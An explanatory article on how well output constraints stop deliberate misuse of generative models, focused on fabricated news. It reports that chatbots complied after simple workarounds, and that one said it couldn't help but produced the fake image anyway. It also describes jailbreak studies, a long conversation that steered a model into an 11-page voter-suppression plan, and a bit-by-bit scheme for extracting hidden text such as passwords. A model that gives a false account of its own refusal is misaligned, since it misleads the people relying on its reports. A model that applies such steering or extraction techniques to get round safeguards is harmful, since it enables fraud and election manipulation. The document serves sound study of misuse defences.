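# How well output restrictions stop deliberate misuse of generative models

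## Output constraints, steering and targeted misuse

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, audio or video in response to a request, usually a written prompt. Companies that offer these models to the public want to keep some outputs from users, such as instructions for making weapons or news invented to deceive. Any measure meant to do this is an output constraint. A developer can limit a customer-service bot to a list of approved answers, train a chatbot to decline certain requests, or run a separate program that checks each reply before the user sees it. A model's output space is the set of all outputs that the model, as deployed, can return to a user.

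Most users never try to get around these constraints, but some do so deliberately. Targeted misuse is the deliberate use of a model to obtain one specific harmful output, such as a realistic newspaper article falsely reporting that a named bank has failed. To get that article, a person has to try to steer the model, which means directing it toward a chosen output through prompts, context, settings or further training.

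### How a language model produces an output

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole reply *x* of *n* tokens is therefore a product:

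$$p(x \mid c)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i},\, c)$$

Here *c* is whatever the model receives before it starts, above all the prompt, and *x*<sub>&lt;i</sub> is the part of the reply already written. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, give the usual formula for turning the score *s* of each token into a probability:

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}$$

The temperature setting, *T*, controls how probability is spread across tokens. A low temperature concentrates it on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it more evenly. Keskar and colleagues use the example of asking for Australia's capital, where a well-trained model puts most of the probability on Canberra and a little on other cities. With invented scores of 5 for Canberra, 3 for Sydney and 2 for Melbourne, and ignoring all other tokens, Canberra gets 84 percent at a temperature of 1, Sydney 11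 and Melbourne 4. Canberra's share rises to 98 percent at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 63 percent at 2.

Developers often exclude the least probable tokens as well. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities together pass a threshold. With a threshold of 90 percent and a temperature of 1, the model can still pick Canberra or Sydney but not Melbourne.

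Because an exponential is never zero, every token has some probability at every step before any such cut. The model's support (the set of outputs with a probability above zero) therefore contains every string of tokens short enough for the model to generate. CTRL, which Keskar and colleagues built, had a vocabulary of roughly 250,000 tokens, which allows about 10<sup>540</sup> different texts of 100 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but they include the bank story. Cutting the tail removes outputs outright, but only those that are improbable given the particular prompt, so a user can restore the story by finding a prompt that makes it probable.

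Most image and video generators start from random noise and remove it over many steps, guided by the prompt, until an image or video remains. Constraints on them mostly act on the training, the prompt or the finished output because, unlike language models, they don't generate words that can be blocked one at a time.

### Fine-tuning, conditions and constraints

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of general text, then fine-tune it by training it further on smaller, chosen data to change how it behaves. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the team trained a second model, the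 reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to adjust GPT-3 toward outputs that the reward model scored highly, and named the result InstructGPT.

Gârbacea and Mei (2022), in *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?*, define a condition as a testable statement about the input and a constraint as a testable statement about the output. For example, "the prompt names a bank" is a condition, and "the reply does not report a bank failure" is a constraint. A hard constraint rules out every output that fails the test, while a soft constraint only makes outputs more likely to pass. Gârbacea and Mei consider constraints much harder to build in than conditions, because training can take the input into account, whereas checking whether outputs satisfy a constraint requires sampling and examining some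 of them.

A constraint against fabricated news is hard to test. Nothing in the text of the bank story shows that the bank is solvent, and the same article might be true next week. A program can check for a newspaper style or a bank's name, but these are only proxies for whether the story is false. Ouyang and colleagues encountered a broader version of this problem, because whether an output is harmful depends on where someone uses it. Even toxic text has legitimate uses, such as producing training data.

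### Where a constraint can sit

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the bank story, and a company runs the chatbot on its own servers. Two constraints are in place before the request arrives, one in the training data and the other in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023) points out that a model is extremely unlikely to write a word that was absent from its training data, but it also describes a study in which filtering the data made a model less likely to produce harmful text and consistently worse on standard benchmarks. Filtering looks hopeless against fake news, since a developer would have to remove news from the data. Fine-tuning can adjust the weights to teach a model to decline such requests, but this refusal training only lowers the probability of the story and doesn't remove it from the support.

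A prompt filter can inspect a request before it reaches the model and block it with a warning or a refusal. In Gârbacea and Mei's terms, the filter tests a condition to try to secure a constraint. Ji and colleagues describe a variant in which another language model rewrites the prompt before passing it on.

If the request gets through, developers can next intervene during decoding, the step that picks tokens. The software can forbid particular words or force the reply into a fixed format. Some developers also monitor the model's internal activity as it writes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that do this and can stop an unsafe answer partway through.

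An output filter then checks the text before the user sees it. It can catch misuse that the prompt filter misses, because an innocent-looking prompt can lead to a reply that is plainly a fake article. Some output checks are simple lookups, such as the blocklists and hash-matching that OpenAI (2025) lists among its guardrails. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known forbidden files, so it can recognise an old image but can't detect a newly written story.

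Finally, restrictions can apply to the user's account. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that a company hosting a model could restrict it to certain applications, watch for misuse, revoke access and limit the rate of requests to prevent anyone from producing misinformation in bulk. These measures act on the user, mostly after misuse has occurred, and a rate limit does little to stop someone who needs only one article.

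The prompt filter and every safeguard after it depend on the company running the model. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, so the user decides whether to keep the filters. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) identifies this as a main difference between forms of release. A developer that hosts a model can track users and enforce limits, whereas users who download it can more easily weaken or disable the controls.

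### Steering uses the same ability that makes a model useful

The user in this example needs no special access, because they rely on the model's ability to follow instructions, which is what companies sell. They ask for an article, then for a more sober tone, a quotation from a regulator and a shorter headline. A novelist or a teacher preparing a class on media literacy would make the same requests.

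The training that produced InstructGPT made it easier to steer toward both less toxic and more toxic outputs. Human raters preferred its outputs to those of GPT-3, at equal size, 85 percent of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues prompted it to be respectful, it produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. When they instructed it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic outputs than GPT-3 models of the same size. They concluded that making models better at following intentions "also makes them easier to misuse", for example to write convincing misinformation. They had not yet trained InstructGPT to refuse, so these results show how the model could be steered without that restriction. Refusal training tries to limit, in certain cases, an ability that the rest of the training strengthens.

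### Average case and worst case

A chatbot can also do harm when nobody intends it, for instance by inventing a bank failure in reply to an honest question about savings. The sensible measure for such accidents is the average failure rate, which is the sum of *D(x)f(x)* over all inputs. Here *D(x)* is the share of ordinary use that consists of input *x*, and *f(x)* is the chance that this input leads to a forbidden output. Someone bent on misuse instead searches for an input where *f* is high and uses it, so the relevant measure for deliberate misuse is the largest *f(x)* they can find.

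A model's average failure rate can differ enormously from its failure rate on a particular input. For example, a model might fail once in 100,000 ordinary uses but every time on one odd input, which makes up one in a billion of those uses. That input adds only a ten-thousandth to the average failure rate. A tester who samples a million ordinary uses will see about ten errors and has one chance in a thousand of encountering the input. The model looks excellent on average, but a user who has found the input can bypass the constraint every time and generate a thousand fake articles as easily as one. If people share the input and it grows to one use in a thousand, the overall failure rate rises about a hundredfold, even though the model hasn't changed.

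OpenAI separately measures how often a model breaks policy in ChatGPT conversations and how well it resists deliberate attacks. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card*, it had the new model write a new final reply to past ChatGPT conversations and estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns would break its harassment policy. Another test covers jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards were meant to prevent. Simulated attackers probe the model, adapt and escalate over several turns, and OpenAI reports how often the model resists in the worst case. Neither figure can be calculated from the other. OpenAI ran both tests on the model without the surrounding filters, so the results don't describe the full product.

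Ji and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the success of a safeguard often depends on how dedicated the user is. Layers of safeguards have become more common since. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers have made their models more robust, but attackers still succeed at a high rate.

### Controllable text, Grover and GPT-2

Researchers wanted to steer text generators well before they worried much about others steering them toward misuse. *Toward Controlled Generation of Text* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) introduced a model that wrote short sentences with a chosen sentiment and tense. Two years later, CTRL used control codes at the start of its input to set the style, subject or task. The field has since come to treat safety as another attribute to control, and the survey *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2024) lists it alongside sentiment,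 theme and style. Developers who restrict a model and users who misdirect it draw on much the same research.

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, studied the use of controllable text generation for propaganda. They trained their model, Grover, on 120 gigabytes of news articles, each divided into web domain, date, authors, headline and body. Given some of these fields, Grover wrote the others, so a user could steer it with little more than a headline and the name of a newspaper. Raters scored human-written propaganda at 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness and Grover's rewritten versions at 2.42. They were judging whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, which depends more on style than substance. Grover's imitations of ordinary news scored lower than real news.

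Zellers and colleagues released Grover to researchers, arguing that it was the best detector of its own articles. Given 5,000 examples of Grover's output, a version adapted for detection distinguished machine-written from human-written articles with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 73 percent for the best other detector. But accuracy was close to chance when the detector had few examples from the particular generator and none from a related one. The detector also did not assess whether an article was true.

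In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but withheld the full version. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) lists misleading news articles first among the possible malicious uses. OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report that they monitored public forums during those nine months and found people discussing misuse but almost nobody attempting it. They acknowledged that this gave little evidence about states and other skilled groups, whose work is hard to observe. Outside partners had also fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. With the final release, OpenAI published a detector that caught about 95 percent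 of the full model's text, which it judged too low to rely on alone.

Staged release limited who could have GPT-2 and when, but not what the model would write, and other groups were already reproducing it before the nine months ended. Solaiman's later survey of releases found that in the following years developers more often closed their language models or limited access to them, especially the larger ones. A company that hosted its model could inspect prompts, withhold replies and close accounts.

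## What happens when models are asked for fabricated news

A user who wants the false bank story can ask a chatbot to write it. Whether the chatbot complies depends on the model, the wording and language of the request, and the country in the story. *JailNewsBench* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) measured this with about 300,000 instructions in 22 languages, based on news from 34 regions.

### How JailNewsBench works

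Kaneko and colleagues started with real articles from 2020 and 2021. For each one, GPT-5 chose a motive that a malicious user might have (financial, political, social or psychological) and wrote an instruction to turn the article into a false one that would serve that motive. Each instruction is an open request for invented details that contradict the original. Native speakers checked the instructions in the test set. The team left out countries with special laws against fake news and countries at risk of unrest, so most of the regions are in the developed world. They also avoided recent news so that nobody could use the material immediately. This may make the models look better than they would on recent news, because they may have learned in training what really happened.

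The team gave nine models the instructions in three forms. The plain form was the instruction alone. The labelled form added an opening that said the task was to write fake news. The jailbroken form combined the instruction with one of five kinds of jailbreak, which the team calls role play, system override, research front, negative prompting and context overload.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4 then judged whether each reply was a refusal. An attack success rate is the share of attempts that yield the forbidden output, as a test defines it, and in this test a reply counts if it doesn't refuse. These are the rates that Kaneko and colleagues report, in percent, averaged over all regions:

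| Model | Plain | Labelled as fake news | Jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.2 | 10.2 | 75.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 49.8 | 12.5 | 77.6 |
| Claude 4 | 47.3 | 11.8 | 76.1 |
| DeepSeek-70B | 64.1 | 13.7 | 82.0 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 67.5 | 15.2 | 84.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 62.9 | 16.9 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.2 | 19.4 | 86.3 |
| Llama3-70B | 60.6 | 18.6 | 78.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 65.8 | 20.3 | 85.2 |

The choice of jailbreak made little difference. With GPT-5, the least successful kind worked 71.7 percent of the time and the most successful 78.0 percent. The last column's averages for Qwen3-30B and Llama3-70B are doubtful, because the paper's separate results for the five kinds of jailbreak average 89.8 percent and 87.6 percent for those models. If the separate results are right, the highest average is close to 90 percent rather than 86.3.

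### The substance of a request and its label

GPT-5 complied with 51.2 percent of the plain requests but only 10.2 percent of the labelled ones. Both forms ask for the same false article, so the 41-point difference comes from the label. The gap is between 35 and 53 points for all nine models, and it is always larger than the increase in compliance from adding a jailbreak to the plain request. The models seem to have learned to refuse misuse more reliably when the wording of the request makes it obvious.

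That can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4 refused about half of the plain requests and must have reacted to something in their substance. The words "fake news" don't trigger a refusal by themselves either, since the negative-prompting jailbreaks also contain them and GPT-5 still complied 74.6 percent of the time.

The labelled rate is a poor guide to how well the models resist targeted misuse, because someone who wants the bank story for a fraud has no reason to call it fake news. The label may still be real evidence about the user, since novelists and teachers also ask for invented articles, but the plain instructions leave little room for innocent purposes. The example that Kaneko and colleagues print asks for an article that damages a rugby team's reputation and shocks its readers.

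Training data may explain part of the weakness. Kaneko and colleagues found 1,397 fake-news items in seven public datasets that researchers use to train or test safety measures. That is 0.33 percent of the total, compared with 4.20 percent for toxic content. (The dataset sizes they list add up to 517,787 items, not the 417,787 they give, which would make the fake-news share 0.27 percent.) Fake news accounts for about one item in 400 in the two largest datasets and about one in 14 in JBB and AdvBench, two small collections built to test jailbreaks.

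If scarcity mattered much, models would probably refuse toxic requests far more often than requests for fake news. The team tested this by rewriting its instructions to ask for toxic or socially biased text instead. Success rates changed by only about 2 to 5 points, and the paper's text and table conflict on the direction. Companies also train on private data that outsiders can't count, so the public datasets are weak evidence about GPT-5 or Claude.

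### How harmful the articles were

A model that doesn't refuse may still write weak propaganda, so the three judge models also scored each article from 0 to 4 on eight criteria, including how closely it resembled professional reporting, how far it departed from the facts and how strongly it urged readers to act. The highest average score any model received was 3.5.

Kaneko and colleagues write that harmfulness was lowest for labelled requests and highest for jailbroken ones. Their table shows nearly the opposite, with labelled requests producing the most harmful articles for eight of the nine models. GPT-5's articles had an average harmfulness score of 3.3 for labelled requests, 2.9 for plain ones and 2.6 for jailbroken ones. A model that accepts an open request for fake news may also fabricate more freely. But GPT-5 accepted only a tenth of the labelled requests, and those may have concerned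 different stories.

The three commercial models refused more often than the six open-weight ones, but the articles they did write were more harmful. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 scored highest on resemblance to professional news. If refusals count as zero harm, the difference in harm between the two groups mostly disappears. Under jailbreaks, GPT-5 then averages about 2.0 and Llama3-8B about 1.9, because the smaller model complies more often but writes worse articles.

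All these scores come from judges that were also among the models tested. Their rankings of harmfulness correlated with those of human raters at 0.68, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is decent for such a loose concept, but the comparison didn't cover the judgments about refusal. Scores on some criteria, such as the size of the topic, also depend more on the original article than on the model.

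### Countries and languages

Kaneko and colleagues contradict themselves about the United States. In the abstract, they write that models resisted requests for fabricated news worse on US topics and in English than on other topics and in other languages, but in the results section they write that models resisted these requests best. Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, found the same pattern as the results section in two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

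Researchers collected 440 false claims that fact-checkers had debunked in eight parts of the world, and asked two models to write an article about each one in eight languages. Native speakers marked each reply as compliance or refusal. Both models complied least often in English and were most cautious about the United States. GPT-4o wrote 77 percent of the articles about claims from Cameroon when asked in English, 93 percent in French and all of them in Urdu.

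The team then turned the claims into templates and inserted names from 195 countries, so that only the target changed. In English, Llama complied 65.6 percent of the time for the United States and 82.0 percent for Yemen. Across all countries, compliance tended to be higher where the United Nations' Human Development Index was lower, though the correlation was modest (−0.36).

Unlike the instructions in JailNewsBench, these requests don't state that the claim is false, so a model has to detect that itself. The pattern likely arises because training data covers American politics far more than Yemen's, which helps models detect false claims about America more often. Some claims may also be more believable about one country than another. In either case, much of the protection seems to depend on the facts available to the model, which don't include whether a bank failed this morning unless someone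 supplies that information.

### Why a false article looks like a true one

Some forbidden outputs, such as racial slurs, can be recognised from the text alone. So can working instructions for a poison, which are dangerous whoever asks for them. But a false news article can look exactly like a true one, and a thriller writer or satirist can use the same words with no intent to deceive.

Suppose 30 percent of the people who ask for a certain text want to deceive someone with it and the rest want it for fiction. A checker that only has access to the text must treat them all alike, either blocking the 70 percent with a legitimate use or allowing the 30 percent who intend to deceive. Better training on such texts doesn't help, because the texts don't contain the information that separates the two groups.

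Changing the style of a false article is also easy. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on rewriting deceptive text to change its tone, wording or apparent credibility while keeping its meaning, so that detectors that rely on those cues miss it.

Models do poorly even at recognising their own fabrications. Kaneko and colleagues gave each model the false articles it had written, along with the true originals, and asked it to classify each as fake or factual. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of fakes a model catches with the share of its "fake" labels that are correct. Guessing would score 50. The models scored between 56 and 68, and GPT-5 scored highest.

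The team also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its answer, on the six open-weight models. The probes scored between 66 and 83 and beat the direct answers for every model. Kaneko and colleagues conclude that models distinguish truth from falsehood internally better than their answers suggest, and that developers could use this to prevent fake news. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The probes learned from labelled examples like those in the test, while the models answered without such training. All the false articles also came from instructions to fabricate with a malicious motive, so a probe could score well by detecting an overheated tone. A probe can also only reflect what the model has already learned, so it can't help verify today's news.

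A developer can look for evidence outside the text instead. Khan and colleagues built a system that turns each request into a web search, retrieves five documents, and has the model write the article only if they support the claim. With this check, the model wrote up to 53 percent fewer false articles. The check also blocked many articles about true claims, nearly all of which the model had written without it. Khan and colleagues suspect that the system tends to refuse when it finds no confirmation. A chatbot with this safeguard might well refuse to help a reporter with the first story about a real bank failure, since nothing on the web would confirm it yet.

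The search can also return planted evidence. In 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked chatbots whether the leader of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The claim came from a fabricated report that imitated a Romanian news outlet and included AI-generated audio. According to Euronews (2025), six chatbots repeated it as fact, and several linked to sites in a pro-Russian propaganda network. An article about the supposed insult would have passed a check that relied on the same sites.

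### Tests of newer models

The nine models in JailNewsBench date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced them. Newer models aren't necessarily harder to misuse. NewsGuard's *Trotz Versprechungen von OpenAI* describes an early experiment in which analysts asked ChatGPT to write up 100 false narratives from NewsGuard's database. The GPT-3.5 version wrote 80 of them, and its successor, GPT-4, wrote all 100.

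The tests of chatbots available in 2026 are much smaller than JailNewsBench. *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by the news site Transformer before the US midterm elections. An anonymous source had told the site that the model could be steered into giving advice on manipulating elections, and Transformer got a similar result on a separate account. Over several days and nearly 50,000 words, the conversation moved gradually from harmless fiction to real elections. It ended with an 11-page plan, including sample posts, for a social media campaign to discourage Americans from voting.

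The campaign's main message drew on real frustration about the cost of living. The campaign deceived people about who was speaking, so a check for false statements would have missed much of it.

Two successes aren't enough to calculate a success rate without a count of failures. In Anthropic's published results for similar simulated influence operations over many turns, Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90 percent of the time and Opus 4.7 did so 94 percent of the time. Stokel-Walker points out that those are different models, but the figures are compatible with what Transformer found. Someone who tries 20 times has a 71 percent chance of succeeding at least once if 6 percent of attempts get an inappropriate response and each attempt is independent, though a real attacker also learns from failed attempts.

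Images are a separate problem because a fake post can gain credibility from the well-known broadcaster it imitates. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Gemini built fake news graphics, only Meta AI refused* reports on an August 2026 test by the German newsroom CORRECTIV. Its researchers asked four chatbots for images of news posts carrying eight false claims, such as the German chancellor's resignation. ChatGPT made most of them immediately and the rest after simple workarounds. In one case it wrote that it couldn't help but generated the image anyway, which suggests that the text refusal didn't control the image generator. Gemini also complied, but its images were visibly worse. Copilot added a small label marking its images as AI-generated, and Meta AI refused to include the false claims.

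In CORRECTIV's test, ChatGPT imitated the German outlets Tagesschau and Bild but not the New York Times or the BBC. OpenAI didn't explain the difference. Safeguards can recognise logos, so a developer could protect Tagesschau's as well as the BBC's. *Grosse Sicherheitslücken bei ChatGPT* (Sommerhalder, 2026) reports that chatbots could also fake posts from existing Swiss outlets. CORRECTIV tested still images, not video, and warned that other prompts or outlets could give different results.

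### Repeating false news and writing it to order

Many tests reported under headlines about chatbots and fake news measure whether a chatbot misleads a person who asks an honest question, rather than whether it will fabricate news on request. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on recent false narratives from China, Iran and Russia, and put them to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims, according to Abu-Fadel's *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (2026).

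Chatbots did worse a year earlier. In NewsGuard's August 2025 audit (also covered by Notebookcheck), ten chatbots gave false answers 35 percent of the time, up from 18 percent in August 2024. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero. Results still vary with the questions. In the same month as the NPR test, the British fact-checkers at Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation about fake images and false claims.

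Progress in correcting false claims for honest users doesn't carry over to targeted misuse. A chatbot that makes such a correction can recognise the false claim, but someone who wants a fabricated article will ask for it in a different way. JailNewsBench gave models the true article along with a request to contradict it, and the commercial models still complied about half the time.

### Whether readers can tell

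It matters more that models write fabricated articles if readers can't easily spot them. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 1,054 people to rate short news texts on two separate scales, one from machine-written to human-written and one from fake to legitimate. The ratings for machine-written texts did not differ significantly from those for human-written texts for any of the six models, including small open-weight ones. They conclude that people can't tell machine-written news from human-written news.

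The comparison with human writing rests on less data than that conclusion suggests. About 98 percent of the texts were machine-written. If the 2,318 judgments were split in the same way, only about 46 concerned human writing, which is enough to reveal only a large difference. The finding that the six models did not differ from each other rests on much more data.

Whether a reader believes the bank story matters more than whether a machine wrote it. *Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports on 504 people who used the same study platform. They were right about machine authorship 58.4 percent of the time, not far above chance, and about fake content 68.1 percent of the time. People who took more than 34 seconds over a text judged its truth correctly in 74.1 percent of cases, compared with 67.3 percent for quicker readers. Accuracy on fake news fell from 71.2 percent in the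 first ten texts to 60.9 percent in the 21st to 30th. The authors call the effects of speed and fatigue exploratory because they did not account for differences between readers.

People who said they were familiar with fake news judged both authorship and truth more accurately in *Can Humans Tell?*, but in *Interrupting the Chain* they were more suspicious and hardly more accurate. The newest model in either study was GPT-4o, so today's models probably write more convincing text than these readers saw. But participants had only the text, while a worried customer can check the bank's website.

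### What a success rate leaves out

An attack success rate measures only whether the model returns the text. A false article does harm only if people see it and some believe it or act on it, and none of the model tests described here tracked whether that happened. The harmfulness scores in JailNewsBench are other models' predictions about texts that the public never read. The reader studies measured belief, but not whether anyone withdrew money or changed a vote.

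A text generator does only part of the work of distributing fabricated news. Stokel-Walker mentions an operation that Anthropic disrupted in 2026, in which commercial propagandists used Claude to write for around 70 fraudulent news outlets and promoted the articles through more than 250 fake commenting accounts. They still needed the outlets and the accounts. However, one well-placed fake can be enough. Notebookcheck reports that in July 2026 a false Tagesschau item, apparently made with ChatGPT, about an attack on Berlin's Christopher Street Day parade circulated on four social networks.

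Success rates also don't measure how much a model adds to what a person could do alone. A competent writer can produce a 400-word story about a failed bank in perhaps an hour without a model. Networks of pro-Kremlin sites were publishing propaganda before generative AI became popular, as NPR notes, and at least one site whose operators use it has since published more. A model adds very little for someone who can write and wants one article in their own language, so a refusal does little to stop them.

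A refusal withholds more from someone who needs hundreds of articles, fluent text in a language they don't speak, or a convincing imitation of a broadcaster's graphics. Wei and colleagues also describe research on disinformation that a model tailors to an audience's politics, community or emotions, which would take a human writer much longer to do for every group. To measure how much a model helps such users, a test would have to compare how much they produced, and how many people believed it, with and without the model.

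## Limiting a model to approved answers, formats or subjects

A checker that has only the text of the bank story can't tell whether the story is false. A developer can avoid that problem by limiting the model's output in advance to a fixed list, template or grammar (a closed output space). If a bank's chatbot can return only 50 approved sentences, and none of them is a news article, it can't produce the story, so nobody has to check for fake news. Looser restrictions let the model write freely within a format or subject, which gives a user a better chance of getting it to write the story.

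### Fixed lists and templates

The tightest restriction is to have the model choose a reply instead of writing one. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, call this the action-selector pattern. Their example is a customer-service chatbot that reads a request and either fetches a link to the customer's last order or directs the customer to the settings page for passwords or payment details. The pattern is meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, but it equally restricts a malicious user, who can at worst make the model pick the wrong action.

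This restriction prevents the chatbot from doing anything else. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this because they doubt that general-purpose systems built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. But they found the action selector suitable for only two of the ten applications they examined, the customer-service chatbot and an assistant that finds and organises files.

Templates allow a little more variety. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) proposes replies made of fixed words and blanks. An email assistant, for instance, could report that "[sender] wants to meet on [date] about [topic]." One model classifies the incoming message to choose a template, and other software can fill in the blanks.

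The developer can read every template before launch, but this checks only the fixed words. A date field can be limited to dates, but a topic field that accepts any text could contain a headline about a failed bank. Restricting each blank to a list of permitted values prevents this, but the number of possible replies then grows quickly. Fifty templates with three blanks each, and 100 permitted values per blank, produce 50 million replies. That is too many for a person to read, though a program can check them against a rule.

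A developer can also limit the input by making users choose from a list of requests. If the model always gives the same reply to the same request, the developer can generate all the replies in advance and store them in a table. Glukhov and colleagues point out that nobody can then exploit the model's weaknesses, because the model is no longer running. They concede that such a table would be far less useful than a language model.

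### How much two permitted replies can convey

Even a very short list of permitted replies doesn't strictly rule out the bank story if users can still write their own requests. Glukhov and colleagues show this with a limiting case in which the model may return only two different strings. A reply chosen from *m* permitted strings can carry up to log<sub>2</sub> *m* bits of information, so a choice between two strings can carry one bit. Computers store all text as bits, so a long enough series of such replies can convey any text.

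Suppose the bank story is 2,400 characters long, or about 400 words. At eight bits per character it takes up 19,200 bits. English is predictable enough that good compression can reduce this to around one bit per character, or 2,400 bits in total. The number of replies needed is the number of bits divided by log<sub>2</sub> *m*:

| Permitted replies | Bits per reply | Replies needed, uncompressed | Replies needed, compressed |
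|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | impossible | impossible |
| 2 | 1 | 19,200 | 2,400 |
| 16 | 4 | 4,800 | 600 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1,920 | 240 |

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that a restriction on outputs alone can't be airtight unless it permits only one string.

The argument depends on strong assumptions. The user must be free to write any input and send as many as they like. The model must not refuse to compose a story that it never displays, and it must report each bit of that story correctly. Glukhov and colleagues thought in 2023 that GPT-4 would struggle with this, but they expected later models with better tools to manage it. The hidden story must also be identical every time, because bits taken from different stories would combine into nonsense. If the model gets 1 percent of the bits wrong, about 8 percent of the characters in an uncompressed story will be wrong. The story would still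 be readable, but if it were compressed, a single error could garble everything after it.

For fake news, the result is mainly of theoretical interest. At ten seconds per query, even the compressed story would take nearly seven hours, and a competent writer could produce it in one hour. A limit of 100 requests a day would stretch this to 24 days. The result is more worrying for short secrets that the user can't make up. A 16-character password stored where the model can read it takes only 128 yes-or-no replies to extract.

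Limiting users to a fixed list of requests removes most of this capacity. With 20 permitted requests, 50 permitted replies and no randomness, a user can learn at most 113 bits, or about 14 characters of text, and the developer can inspect every reply beforehand.

### Grammars enforced during decoding

Many applications need replies that vary in content but keep a fixed form. Programs often exchange data in JSON, a text format made of named fields and their values, and a developer can write a schema that sets which fields a record must have and what type of value goes in each. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains how the company forces a model to follow such a schema. The technique, constrained decoding, works as follows:

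1. Before the model starts writing, the software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid record.
2. At each step, it uses the grammar and the text so far to work out which tokens could come next in a valid record.
3. It gives every other token a probability of zero. In the usual implementation, which *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) sets out, it does this by changing the token's score to minus infinity, because the exponential of minus infinity is zero.
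4. It divides the probabilities of the remaining tokens by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
5. It draws the next token from the new probabilities and returns to step 2.

If *A<sub>i</sub>* is the set of tokens permitted at step *i*, and *p* is the model's original probability, the new probability of a permitted token is

$$q(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)=\frac{p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)}{\sum_{v\in A_i} p(v \mid x_{<i}, c)}$$

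and every other token has a probability of zero. The permitted set changes constantly. An opening brace is valid at the start of a JSON record, for example, but not halfway through a field's name.

Constrained decoding is very good at making a model's output follow a set format. In OpenAI's tests, a version of GPT-4o matched complicated schemas 93 percent of the time with training alone and 100 percent of the time with constrained decoding added. A match isn't guaranteed when a reply hits a length limit or the model refuses, and the system reports refusals separately. OpenAI's current documentation, *Structured Outputs*, lists easy detection of refusals as a benefit.

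The guarantee covers the form of an answer, not whether its content is correct. In the earlier example of Australia's capital, the model gave Canberra 84 percent, Sydney 11 and Melbourne 4. If a developer writes a schema with a list of permitted cities and forgets Canberra, the software removes Canberra and rescales the rest, so that Sydney gets 73 percent and Melbourne 27. Every answer the model can then give fits the schema but is wrong. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) states that the guarantees concern "what the decoder can emit, not what the model prefers".

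A valid record can therefore contain a false story. A schema for news items might require an outlet, a date, a headline and a body. The developer can restrict the outlet to a list and the date to a calendar format, but the body has to accept free text, so it could contain the bank story. OpenAI's sample schema for database queries likewise limits the model to one table, seven columns and six comparison operators, but the value it searches for can be any string.

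*Decode-Time Grammars* includes a way to measure this freedom in bits. A fixed string contributes zero bits, while each token in an unrestricted field contributes up to the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, that is about 18 bits per token, so a 600-token free-text field can carry more than 10,000 bits. How closed an output space is therefore depends on its least restricted field, because a user can get the full text through that field in one reply, without a code.

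Constrained decoding also changes the relative likelihood of permitted outputs. The mask removes tokens that can't lead to a valid record, but it doesn't adjust the probabilities of the remaining tokens for how likely each is to lead to one. In an invented example, a model starts with token A 60 percent of the time and token B 40 percent. After A, only 1 percent of what it would normally write fits the grammar, while after B everything does. If the software let the model write freely and discarded invalid records, 98.5 percent of the remaining records would start with B. Under the mask, 40 percent do. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example with 17 valid strings to which the model assigns equal probability. Each should have a probability of 1/17, but masking makes some more likely than others.

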